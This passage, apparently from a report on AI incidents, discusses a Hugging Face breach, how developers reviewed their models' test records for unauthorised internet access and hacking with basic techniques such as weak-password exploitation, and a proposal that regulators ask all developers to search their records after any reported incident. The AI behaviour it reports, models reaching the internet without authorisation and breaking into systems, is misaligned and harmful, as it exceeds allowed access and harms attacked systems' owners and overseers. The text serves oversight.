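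Even the capability evidence from the Hugging Face breach did not clearly lead a rival to retest its models. OpenAI took the breach as a sign that skills its models had shown in tests also worked against real systems, and planned to review it under its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's review looked for unauthorised internet access and did not assess whether Claude could carry out an equally sophisticated attack. The incidents it found involved only basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Irregular thought the main website attacked in its tests was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken in.

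The incidents alarmed officials and developers, and the calls for a slowdown and an antitrust exemption followed. They also suggest an easier measure that a regulator could take: whenever a developer reports an incident, ask the others to search their test records for the same behaviour and reply within two weeks. Anthropic's search took two days, though a developer with billions of records might need to start with a sample.
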